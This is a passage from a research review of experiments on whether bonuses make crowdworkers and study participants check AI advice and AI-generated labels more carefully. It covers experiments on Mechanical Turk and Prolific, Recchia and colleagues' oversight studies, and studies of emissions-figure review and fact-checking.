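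The bonus probably failed for different reasons on these last two tasks. Workers without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, which left little room to improve. They transcribed only 75.4% of the spoken words correctly, but listening harder may not help someone who cannot make out an accent.

Ho and colleagues recommend running a small flat-pay pilot before offering a bonus, to see whether slower workers do better. This test can mislead, because conscientious or able workers may be both slower and more accurate even if extra time would not help anyone else. With only four tasks, the match between how much effort improves results and how much bonuses help could also be partly luck, though it agrees with the laboratory studies. For AI advice, the relevant effort is checking. A person might be able to improve an answer by working longer on the question and still be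 unable to tell whether the AI's answer is right.

### Fear of rejection under flat pay

Workers on Mechanical Turk can lose even flat pay, because the person who posted the task can reject poor work. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating. Ho and colleagues tested whether this threat affects effort by promising about half of the proofreaders their base payment if they found at least one error. Among workers without a bonus, those with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer errors than those without it.

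Fear of rejection could also explain why higher flat pay improved the proofreading, contrary to Mason and Watts's result. Without the guarantee, workers who received an extra $1 regardless of performance found 1.3 more errors than those who did not, the same gain as with the performance bonus. The performance bonus was cheaper, with total pay averaging $0.97 per worker instead of $1.50. In the image-pair task, workers did about equally well whether they learned of the extra dollar before or after accepting the job, which suggests that gratitude for an unexpected $1 does not explain the proofreading gain. Workers with a performance bonus did better than both groups in the image-pair task.

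Ho and colleagues express this in a model of what workers believe:

expected value = p × chance of base payment + b × chance of bonus − cost of effort

Here p is the base payment and b is the bonus. The worker guesses the chance of receiving each, and both chances may rise with the quality of the work. Suppose a proofreader thinks that careful work raises the chance of receiving the base payment from 80% to 95% and the chance of earning a bonus from 20% to 60%. The proofreader would need to expect at least 20 cents more in pay for the extra effort to be worthwhile.

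| Payment | Expected extra pay for careful work |
|---|---|
| 50 cents, guaranteed | 0 cents |
| 50 cents, with a risk of rejection | 7.5 cents |
| 50 cents at risk, plus a 5-cent bonus | 9.5 cents |
| $1.50, with a risk of rejection | 22.5 cents |
| 50 cents at risk, plus a $1 bonus | 47.5 cents |

Careful work is worthwhile only under the last two schemes. The invented figures reproduce the broad pattern in the proofreading results, including the weak effect of a small bonus. If the proofreader believed that care would not improve their chance of earning the bonus, even a $1 bonus would give them no reason to take more care. Holstein and colleagues connect this to expectancy theory, which holds that people try harder only if they expect the effort to improve their performance and expect better performance to be rewarded.

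Participants on flat pay have something to lose if they fear that their work will be rejected, whereas the accept-or-solve model assumes they have nothing at stake. Comparing flat pay with a bonus may therefore understate the effect of paying for accuracy.

### Interest in the task and other workers' answers

Workers who enjoy a task may try hard whatever it pays. Yin and colleagues found that changes in the bonus affected button clicking more consistently than picture comparison, and they suggest this is because the pictures were more interesting. This is a guess, since they did not measure interest and the tasks differ in other ways. Holstein and colleagues cite stronger evidence from Liang and others, who found that the effect of financial rewards on crowdworkers' effort depended on how interesting they found the task. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of annotation methods, warns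 that relying too heavily on rewards can displace curiosity, and recommends clear feedback and transparent payment rules to counteract this.

Shaw, Horton and Chen compared 14 financial, social and mixed schemes on Mechanical Turk. According to Yin and colleagues, the two schemes that produced better work made a worker's pay depend on other workers' answers. Holstein and colleagues instead emphasise that these schemes prompted workers to think about how their peers would respond. The two explanations are hard to separate because the schemes combined the prompt with the payment rule.

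Ho and colleagues report that four of the 14 schemes paid for performance, and only one of these, which penalised workers for disagreeing with others, clearly differed from the control group. Rewarding agreement had no clear effect, so tying pay to other workers' answers was not enough by itself. Using such a scheme in a study of AI advice is risky, because workers who all see the same advice can easily agree by following it, even when it is wrong.

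Recent annotation projects use bonuses similar to these older ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment on Prolific in which each worker saw nine pairs of responses and chose the better response in each. Two of the nine were golden questions, hidden test items with known answers, and workers earned a bonus only if they got both right. If the golden questions are as hard as the others and errors are independent, a worker who is right 70% of the time has a 49% chance of earning the bonus, and one who is right 90% of the time has an 81% chance. Careful work therefore makes a bonus more likely, but someone who guesses every answer still has a 25% chance.

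Most of these experiments used tasks that a researcher can score objectively. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* cautions that many social science tasks can't be scored this way, so findings about pay and accuracy may not apply to them.

### Undisclosed use of chatbots

Crowdworkers can now get answers from a chatbot without telling the researcher. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used one to summarise research abstracts. They noted that workers have a financial motive, since a chatbot lets them finish more tasks. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) put the figure at around 30% on Prolific. Asking workers directly not to use chatbots and showing the text as an image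 reduced the estimate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

More recent figures vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of chatbot use in the written answers, such as pasted text. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using a chatbot, but could not confirm individual cases. Surveys and summaries both involve writing, where a chatbot saves a lot of work. It saves less for workers who only have to click a label.

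Xu and Malkin paid a flat rate, so their results do not show how a bonus would affect chatbot use. In theory, a bonus could increase or reduce it. A bonus raises the value of a right answer however the worker gets it, so the worker has more reason to use a chatbot if it is more accurate than they are. But the worker also has more to lose if the researcher detects the chatbot and withholds payment.

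The cost of using a chatbot is unlikely to put workers off. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 AI models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and decoding letters. At 25 cents per correct answer, a participant would have made a profit by copying answers from any of the models. Over 20 attempts at a task, the average profit after paying for the model ranged from $2.66 to $3.92, out of a possible $5. Belotti and colleagues didn't test workers, so their results show how much workers could gain by using a chatbot but not how often they use one.

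In a study of AI advice, a worker who secretly consults a chatbot may take longer and catch more errors in the advice, and a researcher could mistake this for the worker's own careful checking.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned bonuses and measured hidden chatbot use. The closest evidence comes from *ChatBench* (2025), which tested how well people answer questions alone and with a chatbot provided by the researchers. The researchers ran one pilot with a bonus for correct answers and one without, knowing that the bonus might tempt people to look up answers on Google or ChatGPT. Average accuracy on mathematics questions was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations with the provided chatbot were slightly longer. If the bonus had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least 19 would favour the bonus about 3% of the time. However, the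 comparisons were probably not independent, and the pilots were separate studies, so differences between their participants could also have contributed.

With the bonus, people who received a weaker chatbot still did worse than people who received a stronger one. If most of them had secretly switched to ChatGPT, that gap should have shrunk, so widespread switching seems unlikely. The comparison cannot rule out occasional use, and it does not apply to the questions that people answered without the researchers' chatbot.

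## Whether participants know about a bonus and believe they can earn it

A bonus can make people check AI advice more carefully only if they know about it and expect extra care to earn it. Participants who are eligible for a bonus may not have heard of it, may misunderstand the rule or soon forget it, or may understand the rule but think they can't meet the target.

### Five conditions that studies often merge

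Researchers can assign or measure each of these conditions separately, though every method has a weakness.

| Condition | How to assign or measure it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The participant is eligible | Randomly assign the pay scheme | Eligibility has no effect on people who don't know about it |
| The participant has heard of the bonus | Randomly choose who sees the announcement | Some people skip the instructions |
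| The participant understands the rule | Ask comprehension questions before the task | A right answer at the start says little about memory later |
| The participant remembers it while working | Show the bonus on screen, or ask about it afterwards | A reminder may itself make people more careful |
| The participant believes effort will earn it | Ask how likely the bonus is with ordinary effort and with extra effort | People may not have thought about this until someone asks |

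Some experiments combine several methods. Holstein and colleagues excluded people who twice failed a comprehension check on the bonus, showed any available bonus beside each picture, and asked participants afterwards how the payment had influenced their decisions. Other experiments used simpler versions of these checks. Marcoccia and colleagues gave reminders before every question, and Yin and colleagues excluded workers who misreported their bonus.

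Dropping people who fail a comprehension check can distort the comparison between groups with and without a bonus. If the bonus group has to learn a more complicated rule, more of its careless members will fail. The remaining members may then do better than the other group even if the bonus has no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving all groups equally hard questions, or by also reporting results for everyone they randomised.

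Participants' beliefs about a bonus can also differ from the rule researchers apply. Kaur and colleagues describe a study in which Das and Chernova told participants that at least the top half would receive $2 for thorough work, then paid everyone the $2. Participants did not know the money was guaranteed, so they could respond only to the announced competition.

A bonus gives people a reason to try harder only if they expect extra effort to raise their chance of earning it, as in Ho and colleagues' model of crowd work. If someone expects a 5% chance of earning a £6 bonus whether or not they try harder, the bonus gives them no reason to do so, even if they know exactly how the bonus is awarded.

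These conditions can greatly reduce a bonus's average effect. Suppose that 90% of a bonus group read the announcement, 80% of those understand it, 70% of those keep it in mind, and half of those think effort will earn the bonus. Only about 25% of the group then meets every condition. If the bonus raises accuracy by 10 percentage points for them and does nothing for the others, the group's average rises by 2.5 points. Detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes about 16 times as many participants. An experiment can therefore find no effect even when the bonus works well for the people who meet every condition.

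### An experiment that randomised awareness

In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which participants to tell about a bonus for which everyone was eligible. The effect of the bonus was a secondary question. The paper was mainly about scalable oversight, the problem of how people can judge answers from AI systems that know more than they do.

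The researchers recruited 192 people in the UK through Prolific. Each participant answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first gave the probability that each option was right, then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, for as long as they wished and gave new probabilities. The researchers had tested the questions on the model beforehand and selected them so that its initial answer was right on exactly three of the four.

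The experiment had a 2 × 2 design. Half of the participants read arguments that the model had written for both options before starting their own conversation with it. Independently of this, half learned that they could earn £6.

To decide who earned the £6 bonus, the researchers planned to show GPT-3.5 a participant's conversations, tell it to imitate the participant's questioning strategy, and test it on 72 similar questions. The model got 75% of these right without help, and a participant would earn the bonus if the imitation raised its accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. Participants' success on their own four questions did not count toward the bonus.

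According to the appendix, the researchers promised the aware group that if the imitation succeeded, "we'll pay you a bonus of £6". In the same case, they promised the unaware group only that "we'll let you know". Both groups also read that successful participants would join a pool of "super-contributors" whom the researchers hoped to invite to more exclusive studies.

The unaware group therefore also had something to gain from good questioning. This study paid £18.16, so an invitation to one similar study could be worth three times the £6 bonus. The experiment tested adding the bonus to a possible benefit both groups already knew about, which is a smaller change than introducing a reward where none existed.

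Right after the announcement, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen if the imitation succeeded. The correct answer differed between the groups, so the question could test whether people understood their own version. Recchia and colleagues excluded people for poor comprehension only if they got more than three of the tutorial's questions wrong. The tutorial had six such questions, or seven for people who saw the arguments, so someone could misunderstand the bonus and stay in the study. The paper doesn't report how many people answered the bonus question correctly. It also reports no later check that the aware group remembered the £6, although participants typically spent 29 minutes on the main task after the tutorial.

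Awareness of the bonus had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes:

- how often participants chose the right answer
- the probability they gave to the right answer
- the probability they gave to the AI's initial answer, which is the measure of reliance
- calibration, or how well their stated probabilities matched their actual results.

Across all participants, accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. When Recchia and colleagues analysed the two awareness groups separately, the aware group was significantly less accurate than the model and the unaware group was not. This pattern doesn't suggest that the bonus helped, but it doesn't show that the bonus did harm either, because a significant result and a non-significant one can come from groups that barely differ.

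### How much the null result can rule out

Recchia and colleagues chose their sample size to compare the accuracy of all 192 participants with that of the model alone. They wanted an 85% chance of detecting a small difference, a fifth of a standard deviation. To test the bonus, they had to compare two groups of about 96, and a difference that small would then reach statistical significance only about 28% of the time.

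The paper does not give the size of the difference between the awareness groups or its confidence interval. The accuracy figures for the groups with and without arguments, which were about the same size, allow a rough estimate of the interval. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points, which implies about ±6 points for the difference between two groups. If the bonus had raised accuracy by 5 points, the experiment would probably have missed the effect.

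Over-reliance is even harder to assess, because the AI's initial answer was wrong on only one question per participant. Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 of those 192 questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the experiment needed the bonus to change that success rate by about 20 percentage points. The AI's advice also sometimes differed from its initial answer, and in 20 of the 72 cases it supported the right answer during the conversation.

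However, the sample was large enough to detect a strong influence on reliance. People who read arguments for both options multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's initial answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for people who did not. This difference was statistically significant, and the comparison split the sample in half, as the £6 comparison did, so the study would probably have detected an equally large effect of the £6.

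Another reason to expect little effect is that neither group stood to gain or lose money on any individual answer. A participant who questioned the AI skilfully and then chose the wrong option could still, in principle, earn the £6. Someone hoping for the bonus therefore had a reason to ask better questions but no direct financial reason to reject bad advice.

Participants also had little basis for judging how to earn the bonus. They would have had to predict how well a language model could copy their approach and whether the approach would work on questions they had not seen. Nobody earned it. The closest participant, who had particularly long conversations, had an approach that brought the model to 84.9%, when 85% was required. Participants did not know that everyone would fail, so the outcome is not direct evidence of what they believed about their chances, and Recchia and colleagues do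 not report asking them.

The tutorial, main task and final tests took about 65 minutes in total, so the base pay came to about 28 pence a minute. If participants valued their time at that rate, ten more minutes questioning the AI would be worth £2.80. To spend that time for the £6 bonus alone, they would have to believe it would raise their chance of earning the bonus by about 47 percentage points. If they thought the chance would rise only from 5% to 10%, the expected gain would be 30 pence, enough to justify about one extra minute across all four questions.

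The base pay may have encouraged careful work in both groups, because it was three times the maximum bonus and workers on Prolific may fear losing it if they appear careless. The instructions also told everyone to be as thorough as possible, said that spending more than ten minutes on a question was fine, and recommended techniques such as restarting the conversation to see whether the AI contradicted itself. If the pay and instructions had already led participants to give most of the effort they were willing to give, the £6 bonus could have added little.

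Extra effort may also have had limited value because participants could not search the internet and had only their own knowledge and the AI's replies. Recchia and colleagues found that in 40 of the 72 cases where participants overcame a wrong initial answer, the participants had drawn out contradictions, combined information from different questions, or both. This suggests that effort could improve performance at least somewhat, but the researchers did not test whether more questioning would have helped the others.

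The experiment is reasonable evidence that mentioning a remote £6 reward does not greatly change reliance among well-paid people who have already received detailed advice on checking. It is weak evidence about a bonus for each right answer. It is also easy to overlook, because *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter conference version of the paper, describes the study as a preliminary experiment and leaves out the comparison between participants who knew about the reward and those who did not.

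### Pay and instructions changed together in the second study

The second study by Recchia and colleagues offered a much more direct bonus, but only to people who took part later. The researchers recruited 106 UK freelancers through Upwork, a marketplace for contract work. Each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks on the same subjects, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half the participants, chosen at random, also received AI-generated guidelines suggesting what to look up.

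The researchers ran the study in two waves. After the first, they decided that its instructions and incentives were inadequate and changed both.

| | Wave 1 (67 people) | Wave 2 (39 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per completed question | $17.50 | $17.50 |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | $15 per correct answer |
| Other extra pay | $100 for explaining their reasoning | $20 for learning the instructions |
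| Written reasoning | Optional | Required |
| Participants who finish early | Use the remaining time to check claims in the AI's answer | May stop |
| Start of the 20-minute timer | Before reading the question | After reading the question, the AI's answer and any guidelines |
| Accuracy without guidelines | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy with guidelines | 72% | 75% |

Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned the guidelines within each wave, but not the two pay schemes. Everyone in the second wave had the new pay, the new instructions and a later start, so comparing the waves cannot separate the effects of these changes. Some of the changes may have worked against each other, because the bonus gave people a reason to check the AI's claims while the new instructions no longer told them to use spare time to do so.

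In the first wave, people with guidelines did significantly worse than people without them, but this difference disappeared in the second wave. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the bonus and the permission to take longer may have encouraged thorough research in both groups and hidden the harm from the guidelines. They also note that the second wave was smaller, which makes any difference harder to detect.

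The change between the waves could easily be due to chance. In the first wave, people with guidelines gave the right answer a final score 0.28 lower on the log-odds scale than people without them. In the second wave, they scored it 0.05 higher. If the groups within each wave were about equal in size, that shift of 0.33 is about 1.4 times its standard error, too small to be statistically significant.

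The bonus was large, but much of it rewarded answers that people could get right without checking. According to the paper, it applied to 45 questions, although each participant answered 48. Someone who accepted all of the AI's answers would expect to get about 34 of those 45 right and earn about $506 in bonuses. If careful research raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, they would earn another $67.50 over the 45 questions. At 20 minutes a question, that research would take 15 hours, so checking would earn an extra $4.50 an hour.

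This may help explain why few people in the second wave spent more than 20 minutes on a question, even though they were allowed to. At their basic rate of pay, another ten minutes was worth $8.75. The extra time would have to raise the chance of a right answer by 58 percentage points for the expected bonus to increase by that amount. Recchia and colleagues do not report whether participants reasoned this way.

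Even with $15 at stake on a question, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them, including when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. The bonus did not eliminate the problem, but it is unclear whether it helped, because the study had no group that worked under the same instructions without a bonus.

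It is also unclear whether participants in this study knew about the bonus. The appendix reproduces the detailed instructions for the second wave, but these do not mention the $15, and the paper reports no check that participants understood or remembered the offer. The researchers also let participants pass the work to someone else, and at least one did. Someone who takes over the work may not know about the bonus or receive it.

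### How researchers describe and justify incentives

Papers in this field often don't report whether participants knew about a bonus. Kaur and colleagues extracted what their 97 papers, all from before the end of November 2023, said about payment and sorted the passages into themes.

Of the papers reviewed, 83 mentioned base pay and 52 mentioned a bonus. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts. When they did explain base pay, they usually referred to a minimum wage, a platform's recommendation or a pilot study that measured how long the task took. They explained the size of a bonus even less often.

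In 36 of the papers, researchers gave a purpose for the incentive, usually to make the experiment more like a real decision. Some wanted to simulate stakes, and others wanted participants to pay attention or perform well. A researcher who pays a bonus for these reasons assumes it affects behaviour, but only 12 of the 97 papers discuss what effect the incentives had or might have had.

In some of those 12 papers, researchers doubt that payments can reproduce the pressures of real work, and in others they suggest that pay might explain an unexpected result. Researchers deliberately varied the incentive in only a few. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards reduced over-reliance in their maze task. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found that the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, at least within the limited range they tried. The two results are compatible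 because trust differs from reliance and the tasks also differed.

Only five papers discussed how researchers told participants about the incentives. Even if all five offered a bonus, they are fewer than one in ten of the 52 papers that mentioned a bonus. Kaur and colleagues caution that some researchers may have explained the bonus carefully without reporting it. The count therefore measures how often researchers report what they told participants, and is weak evidence of how many participants were unaware of the bonus.

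One of the five was an experiment by Green and Chen, who asked people to estimate risks. They explained the reward during the tutorial and included a question about it in the comprehension test. The payment depended on a Brier score, the square of the gap between a person's stated probability and what happened, so a wider gap meant lower pay. Under a simple version, the share of the maximum bonus that a person earns is

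share earned = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose that a participant thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening. Saying 70% earns 79% of the maximum on average, while saying 100% earns 70%. The rule rewards honesty, but a participant who has not understood it may assume that bold answers pay best. In that case a bonus meant to improve accuracy could encourage overconfidence.

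Simpler rules can also be hard to judge during a task. Kaur and colleagues report that Dressel and Farid paid participants $5 if their overall accuracy exceeded 65%. Participants could easily remember that rule and still have little idea whether they were near the threshold. Lu and Yin picked one decision at random and paid $1 if the participant had got it right. With 20 decisions, such a rule makes each right answer worth 5 cents on average, though some participants may think only of the dollar.

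Kaur and colleagues may have missed work in economics or psychology journals, because they took the papers for their review from an earlier list and six conference series. The review builds on Simran Kaur's 2024 master's thesis, which contains the same counts. Kaur lists the project's single-person team as a limitation. The review's count of 41 papers with only base pay also looks wrong, because its other totals imply 36.

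### A procedure for designing incentives

Kaur and colleagues turned their findings into a five-step procedure. Researchers first decide what the incentive should achieve, such as fair pay or more realistic stakes. They then set the base pay, taking into account the task's difficulty and duration. If they want a bonus, they choose its size, what kind of behaviour earns it, how to measure that behaviour, and how to convert the measure into money. During the study they ask participants what they think of the pay, and afterwards they consider whether the scheme worked as intended and how it might have affected the results.

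Kaur and colleagues applied the procedure to two published experiments. One paid people £9 an hour, with no bonus, to judge the harm caused by wrong decisions about hate speech. The judgements had no right answers to reward, so Kaur and colleagues recommended a bonus for correctly answering questions about the task instructions.

In the other experiment, participants planned trips with AI advice and earned 20 pence for each accurate answer. Kaur and colleagues considered paying more for right answers when the AI was wrong, which would discourage blind acceptance. They decided against it because the original researchers wanted to observe how much people relied on the AI without encouragement. Paying a bonus for the behaviour a study measures can change the study's result.

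The procedure's reporting template covers the first three steps. Researchers fill in the purpose, the base rate and the reason for it, the maximum bonus, the performance measure and the payment rule. They also report the average and median amounts participants received. The template has no field for how researchers announced the bonus, how many participants understood the rule, or whether anyone remembered it. Kaur and colleagues leave feedback to the researchers' discretion and suggest asking whether the pay was fair and whether the bonus was motivating, but a person could answer both questions without being able to state the rule.

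For the first study by Recchia and colleagues, a completed template would show a base payment of £18.16, a maximum bonus of £6 and an average bonus of zero. Readers could tell from the zero that the target was very hard to reach, but not that only half of the participants had heard about the £6, or that the other half also hoped to be chosen for future studies.

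## Bonuses for reviewing AI-generated labels and ratings

Some workers are paid to accept or correct labels or ratings proposed by an AI system. Two studies from 2025 tested whether a bonus for accuracy improves this work, one on figures from company reports and the other on fact-checking. In both, the bonus made little difference to overall accuracy.

### A prize for checking emissions figures

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 workers in the US through Prolific. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions and, with each table, a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted for a given year and type of emission. The worker marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had produced the figures themselves, so they could decide which ones were wrong.

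They varied three features of the task and randomly assigned workers to the eight possible combinations:

- **Early quality.** The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Correction work.** Workers who marked a figure as incorrect either moved straight on or first had to type the right value.
- **Bonus.** Half of the workers saw a screen just before the first table that offered 75 pence to the most accurate 10%. The other half saw no such offer.

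Everyone earned £1.95 for the task. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, on which four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

The bonus was a small tournament prize that went to one worker in ten, so it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per worker. Workers spent about nine minutes on the tables, which makes that average equal to roughly 20 seconds of base pay.

Workers who could win the prize made slightly more corrections, including needless ones, but they were no more accurate. The quality of the early AI labels made no meaningful difference either. Requiring workers to type a value led them to miss more errors but make fewer needless corrections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for workers who did not have to type anything.

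*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, gives the full regression results. The table below uses them to compare the effects of the bonus, the requirement to type corrections, and workers' attitudes to AI, which a survey had measured a week earlier. The effects are approximate and in percentage points, and those for the bonus and the typing requirement are averaged over the other experimental conditions. The conversion to percentage points assumes that workers missed about a third of the errors and changed about a third of the correct figures, as the reported accuracy rates imply.

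| Comparison | Errors missed | Correct figures changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus or no bonus | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Typed value required or not | +5 | −7 | +1 |
| More or less favourable to AI than the median | +7 | −3 | −3 |

With so many workers, the estimates for the bonus are fairly precise. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 1 point worse to 1 point better, and the interval for missed errors from about 3 points fewer to 2 points more. The regression compares workers who spent similar amounts of time on the task, so its estimates would leave out any benefit that came only from people working longer. But the simple comparison between the groups doesn't adjust for time, and it also showed no meaningful difference.

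A bonus might still help in some versions of the task. In the thesis, workers with both the bonus and the typing requirement made fewer corrections than the separate effects would predict, and Beck suggests that the extra work outweighed the bonus. The evidence is weak because only two of the 16 interaction estimates were statistically significant, and those two were for overlapping outcomes. Beck and colleagues later reported that including interactions did not meaningfully change the main results.

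### The cost of making a correction

The typing requirement adds work that is missing from the accept-or-solve model Holstein and colleagues used. A worker could check a figure, notice that it was wrong and still accept it to avoid finding and typing the right one. A bonus for accuracy therefore has to compensate workers for correcting figures as well as checking them.

Even quick corrections can take more effort than a small prize justifies. At five seconds each, correcting the four wrong figures would take 20 seconds, and that time would be worth about as much as the prize was on average. The worker would have to spend that time for a prize they probably would not win.

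Avoiding work may not be the only reason for the change in behaviour, since it does not explain why accuracy rose slightly. A worker who has to supply a replacement must look for one, and may find that the AI's figure was right. According to the thesis, workers took longer when they had to type corrections, which fits this explanation. This also means the requirement could be useful with a better AI. If the AI were wrong on one figure in ten and the effects in the table stayed the same, requiring a typed value would raise accuracy by about 6 points.

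When missed errors are the main concern, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group mark figures as right or wrong and a different group correct those marked wrong. The first group would then save no work by accepting a bad figure.

### Attitudes to AI

The survey of attitudes to AI and automation had been completed by 1,230 workers in the final sample. Those with more favourable views missed more errors, and this difference was much larger than the one between workers with and without the bonus. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so another trait correlated with liking AI might explain the result.

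Sceptics also had an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. They caught more errors than the workers who favoured AI, but they also changed more correct figures. If the AI were wrong on one figure in ten, the same tendencies would make the workers who favoured AI about 2 points more accurate than the sceptics. Hiring sceptical reviewers therefore won't always work as a substitute for paying reviewers to check.

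### A bonus of an hour's pay for fact-checkers

The bonus experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* offered much more money. Google DeepMind researchers tested whether a bonus would reduce over-reliance on AI in fact-checking, as a larger reward had in the maze study. Workers on Prolific judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. They could search the web, and some also had help from an AI fact-checker that collected evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict.

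The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdict was right on about 60% of them, fewer than people got right without help. Workers had either no AI help, the AI's search results and selected evidence, or the evidence plus the AI's reasoning and verdict. The researchers ran each version both with and without a bonus.

To earn the bonus, a worker had to rate at least six sentences and get at least 80% of the ratings right. The bonus equalled the worker's hourly rate, so it doubled the pay for an hour's work.

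The table shows the percentage of ratings that were correct. The last two columns split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right, including for workers who did not see it. Entries marked "about" are calculated from the overall accuracies and the regression results, and may be off by a few points.

| AI help | Bonus | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.4% |
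| None | Yes | 68.9% | about 70% | 67.1% |
| Search results and evidence | No | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results and evidence | Yes | 72.4% | about 77% | about 66% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | No | 69.8% | 86% | about 44% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Yes | 67.1% | about 84% | about 42% |

The bonus did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three versions. The researchers concluded that it reduced the benefit of AI help without significantly reducing over-reliance.

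The evidence that the bonus reduced the benefit of AI help is weak. Workers who saw the search results and evidence were more accurate than workers with no help, by 6.0 points without a bonus and 3.5 points with one. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the difference between the two gains is about 0.9 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The result on over-reliance depends on how the researchers measured it, which was by how much less accurate people with AI help were than people without it on sentences the AI got wrong. For workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, this gap grew from about 17 points without the bonus to about 25 points with it. Most of the increase came from people without help, who were more accurate with the bonus.

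A more direct question is whether the bonus helped people who saw a wrong verdict. The regression results give an approximate answer on the log-odds scale. On sentences the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.34 for people with no AI help. Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict lowered the log-odds by 0.77 without the bonus and by 1.11 with it. The bonus's effect on people who saw the verdict was therefore

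0.34 − 1.11 + 0.77 = 0.00

The 95% interval probably runs from about −0.35 to 0.35, which is consistent with a modest improvement but not with one as large as the 0.93 in the maze study.

For people without AI help, the improvement from 61.4% to 67.1% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. If the improvement was real, the bonus helped people judge difficult sentences on their own, but not when they could see the AI's reasoning and verdict.

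The timing of the experiment makes this harder to establish. The researchers ran the bonus group without AI help at the same time as the groups without a bonus, but ran the two bonus groups with AI help a week later. Each group also had different workers. In a later round, people with no AI help and no bonus got 74.1% right on the same 280 sentences, up from 67.3%, which the researchers attribute partly to practice. That increase is larger than any difference between the bonus and no-bonus groups. The comparison without AI advice is therefore the best controlled.

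### Whether the bonuses were too small

Beck and colleagues suggest that their 75 pence prize may have been too small. They tested only one amount, so they can't tell whether a larger prize would have worked. They also announced the prize on a single screen and do not report checking whether workers remembered it.

Neither problem explains the fact-checking result well. That bonus was worth an hour's pay, and it appears to have slowed workers down by about the same amount in all three versions of the task. This suggests that they knew about the bonus and responded to it, though the slower pace could also reflect differences between the groups.

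The fact-checkers also had less to gain from rushing. They earned an hourly rate, so spending longer on a sentence did not reduce their pay, and their instructions were to put quality before quantity. Workers on the emissions task earned the same £1.95 however long they took, so each extra minute lowered their hourly earnings. A bonus should have been able to change working time more on the emissions task, but the prize was tiny.

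### Whether people were already trying hard

Beck and colleagues think many of their workers were already doing their best. Some wrote to the researchers to say they found the work motivating, and workers often spent longer on a table than expected. Accuracy also varied greatly between tables, which would be unlikely if people were giving the same answer every time without reading.

The fastest quarter of workers missed more errors than everyone else. In the regression, the next-fastest quarter had about 42% lower odds of missing an error than the fastest, and slower workers did little better than that. Careful people may simply take longer, but the pattern suggests that some workers could have done better by trying harder. Beck and colleagues do not report whether the bonus changed how long people spent.

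In the fact-checking study, workers with a bonus took longer, but their overall accuracy barely changed. The longer times suggest that workers had not already been spending as much time as they were willing to. Extra time may have helped little in judging these sentences, which would fit the finding from crowd work without AI that bonuses help only where effort improves the answer.

### Whether people could detect the errors

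Workers were worse at catching emissions errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or type of emission, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the rules in the instructions.

A table from BlackBerry's report was even harder, because recognising that the AI's figure was correct required knowing two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of workers accepted the figure, so they did much worse than if they had guessed or trusted the AI. More effort is unlikely to help someone who misunderstands the rule, and may make them more likely to reject a correct answer.

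If the seven scored tables included both BlackBerry's and the one with the rule error, as the reported rates suggest, those two tables produced nearly two-thirds of all mistakes. But they cannot fully explain why the bonus failed. Workers also missed 18% of spelling errors and about 23% of figures from the wrong cell, which they could have found by rereading the table. Catching half of these would have reduced missed errors by about 8 points, well outside the interval for the bonus's effect. Beck and colleagues do not report the effect on each type of error, so it is unclear whether the bonus helped with the errors people could find.

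### Whether the targets were worth aiming for

On the emissions task, a rough calculation from the accuracy rates suggests that a worker had to get at least six of the seven scored tables right to finish in the top 10%. At least one of those six had to be one of the two hardest tables, where careful reading may not have been enough. Workers also could not tell how well their competitors were doing.

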